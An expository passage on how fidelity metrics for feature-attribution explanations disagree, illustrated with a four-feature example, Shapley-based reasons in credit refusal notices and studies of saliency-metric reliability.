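Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they can put two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. They prove that this holds for every pair among infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, using a function of four on/off features. All four are on in the input, and switching one off sets it to zero. The function has these values:

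| Features on | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Dividing the scores by 20 would turn them into probabilities without affecting any ranking. Infidelity is measured here by switching off one feature at a time, while the other two criteria use each explanation's top two features.

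| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first attribution matches the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so its sufficiency is the worst of the three. Features 2 and 3 alone give the highest score. The last attribution is best on comprehensiveness, because switching off features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19 points, although switching them off separately lowers it by only 2 and 1.

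Part of this disagreement arises only when features interact. If their contributions add up, comprehensiveness and sufficiency sum to the total change in the model's output from switching off every feature, so an explanation that does better on one also does better on the other.

Infidelity can disagree with both even for a linear classifier, because it depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. For $3x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, attributions of 10 and 0 rank the more important feature first but have an infidelity of 26.5, while attributions of 2.4 and 2.6 rank it second and have an infidelity of 0.36.

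The proof shows that reversals can happen but does not show that they are common. Occlusion would give the first attribution, but Shanklin and colleagues chose the other two to produce the reversals.

### The three parts of a criterion

To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues divide a criterion into three parts: which altered inputs it compares with the original, how it assesses the model's response to each, and how it combines the assessments into one score. The table applies this division to five of the eight criteria they analyse, with signs set so that a higher score is always better.

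| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes $I$ | Minus the squared gap between predicted and observed change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Drop in output, paired with the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features deleted | Drop in output | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only selected features kept | Minus the drop in output | Mean |
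| Insertion area | Growing sets of top features restored | Output | Mean |

ROAR does not fit this scheme because it trains a new model.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria share one idea of fidelity, that an explanation's claims about the model should be true. But a list of features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. On this view, fidelity is not fully specified until someone says what the explanation is for.

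### The bank's procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, propose a method for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The authors worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The method, Baseline Shapley or B-Shap, compares the refused applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve:

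1. Compute the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, for the applicant and the reference.
2. Group closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds among the factors by Shapley values, with the reference's values standing in for absent factors.
4. Report the factors with the largest values.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. They trained a neural network on ten features and constrained it so that, for instance, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. Applicants with a default probability above 0.25 are refused credit, and the reference has a default probability of 0.016.

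Grouping features can change which reasons an applicant receives. For one applicant with a default probability of 0.858, the three largest contributions without grouping were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (31.3% of the difference), the amount past due (28.9%) and the age of the applicant's credit history (26.5%). With grouping, the two largest were late payments (75.7%) and credit age (30.2%), which total more than 100% because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. A notice with two reasons would mention credit age only if the bank grouped the features.

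Grouping also reduces the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, because switching correlated features separately can create combinations unlike any real applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the selection rule as a fidelity criterion. Let $N$ be a notice that names $k$ factors, and let $D$ be a random set of factors that one resets to the reference's values. If $s$ is the log-odds of default, the notice's score is

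$$\operatorname{corr}_D\left(s(x) - s(x \text{ with } D \text{ reset}),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right).$$

The comparisons are resets of a set of factors $D$, with set sizes weighted as in KernelSHAP. For each reset, the assessment pairs the fall in the log-odds with the share of the notice's factors that are in $D$. The aggregation is the correlation between these two quantities across resets. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of equal length, this score ranks notices in the same order as the average B-Shap value of their named factors.

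The bank's procedure therefore always gets the best possible score on this criterion. The score is not evidence that the procedure is faithful, because the criterion was derived from the procedure. The criterion is useful for showing which choices the bank would have to defend.

### Which choices the law supports

A reference close to the approval threshold is the best-supported choice. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the first method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Such a reference also serves the notice's educational purpose. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history on how consumers benefit from learning, for example, that the problem was a recent change of job.

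B-Shap allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues' demonstration does not use one. Another of their applicants had a default probability of 0.294, just above the threshold. In log-odds, the applicant is at −0.88, the threshold at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. Only 7% of the difference that B-Shap explains therefore lies between the applicant and the threshold. The other 93% lies between the threshold and the reference, which represents someone who would pass easily.

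The law does not fully settle the matter, because the second official method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. A reference at the threshold also has practical drawbacks. Nair and colleagues point out that the threshold's position in feature space is an estimate, and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

How explanations should treat interactions between factors remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. B-Shap divides the joint effect equally, so credit history and utilisation receive 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history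 or utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The common fidelity criteria also rank explanations differently for this applicant. The table shows their results on the log-odds, with each removed factor set to the reference's value.

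| Two reasons | Average B-Shap value (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Late payments, credit history | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

The bank's choice of reasons ranks higher on sufficiency, but naming credit history instead of inquiries ranks higher on comprehensiveness. An applicant who wants to know what to correct has reason to prefer comprehensiveness. But if an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test of single corrections would identify neither. Shapley values would attribute part of the penalty to each, though they are subject to the impossibility theorems.

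Neither the statute nor the official interpretation states how to rank joint effects. The choice of ranking matters less if the notice lists enough reasons, and four would cover every factor in this example. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the assessment and the aggregation to future work.

### Unreliable metrics or different questions

The metrics may instead disagree because some are unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability tests from psychology, where a measure that gives inconsistent results cannot be valid. They used four attribution methods, plus an edge filter as a baseline, to explain a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They scored the explanations of 10,000 images in three ways: by removing the most relevant pixels first, by removing the least relevant first, and by correlating each pixel's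 attribution with the effect of removing it.

One test asks whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge filter. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour reduced these two values to 0.22 and 0.13.

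This is good evidence that a method's average score is a poor guide to which explanation to trust for the next image. It is weaker evidence that the metrics are wrong, because even a perfect metric would have a low alpha if one method were more faithful on some images and another on others. The lower values with random colours give more reason to suspect the metrics, because drawing colours at random adds noise to the score.

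Tomsett and colleagues also found that the metrics disagreed. The test that removes the most relevant pixels first ranked either SHAP or gradient times input highest, depending on the replacement value. The test that removes the least relevant pixels first ranked gradient times input last and favoured the edge filter, which ignores the network. Across images, the two scores correlated positively for every method, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.77. A high score is good in one test and bad in the other, so explanations that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A likely reason is that the network's output falls quickly on some images whichever pixels are removed, which raises both scores.

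Tomsett and colleagues caution that they tested only one network and one data set. Shanklin and colleagues describe a later comparison, by Chan, Kong and Liang in 2022, that counts how often each fidelity metric ranks a faithful explanation above a random one. They also quote Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, who concluded in 2025 that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Also in 2025, Azzolin and colleagues doubted that fidelity is always a sensible design goal for networks that process graphs.

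The two views are compatible because they explain different kinds of disagreement. The reversals in the four-feature example reflect different questions about the model, and better measurement could not remove them because they involve no noise or estimation. Noise from random colours is a measurement error that averaging over more draws would reduce. ROAR's near-perfect reversal of the expected order in the F-Fidelity experiments is also hard to defend as the answer to a different question, since the order came from adding noise to a single explanation. Other cases are less clear. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value may belong to either category.

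A lender that states what an explanation is for still has some freedom in choosing the criterion. It could compute several explanations, pick the most convenient, and then look for a criterion that favours it. Such a criterion is easy to find for the gradient, occlusion and Shapley values, because Yeh and colleagues proved that each is the best possible explanation under some version of infidelity. Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the criterion and its justification, which would let auditors challenge the choice. Fixing the reference, the grouping and the number of reasons before computing any explanation would be a stronger safeguard.
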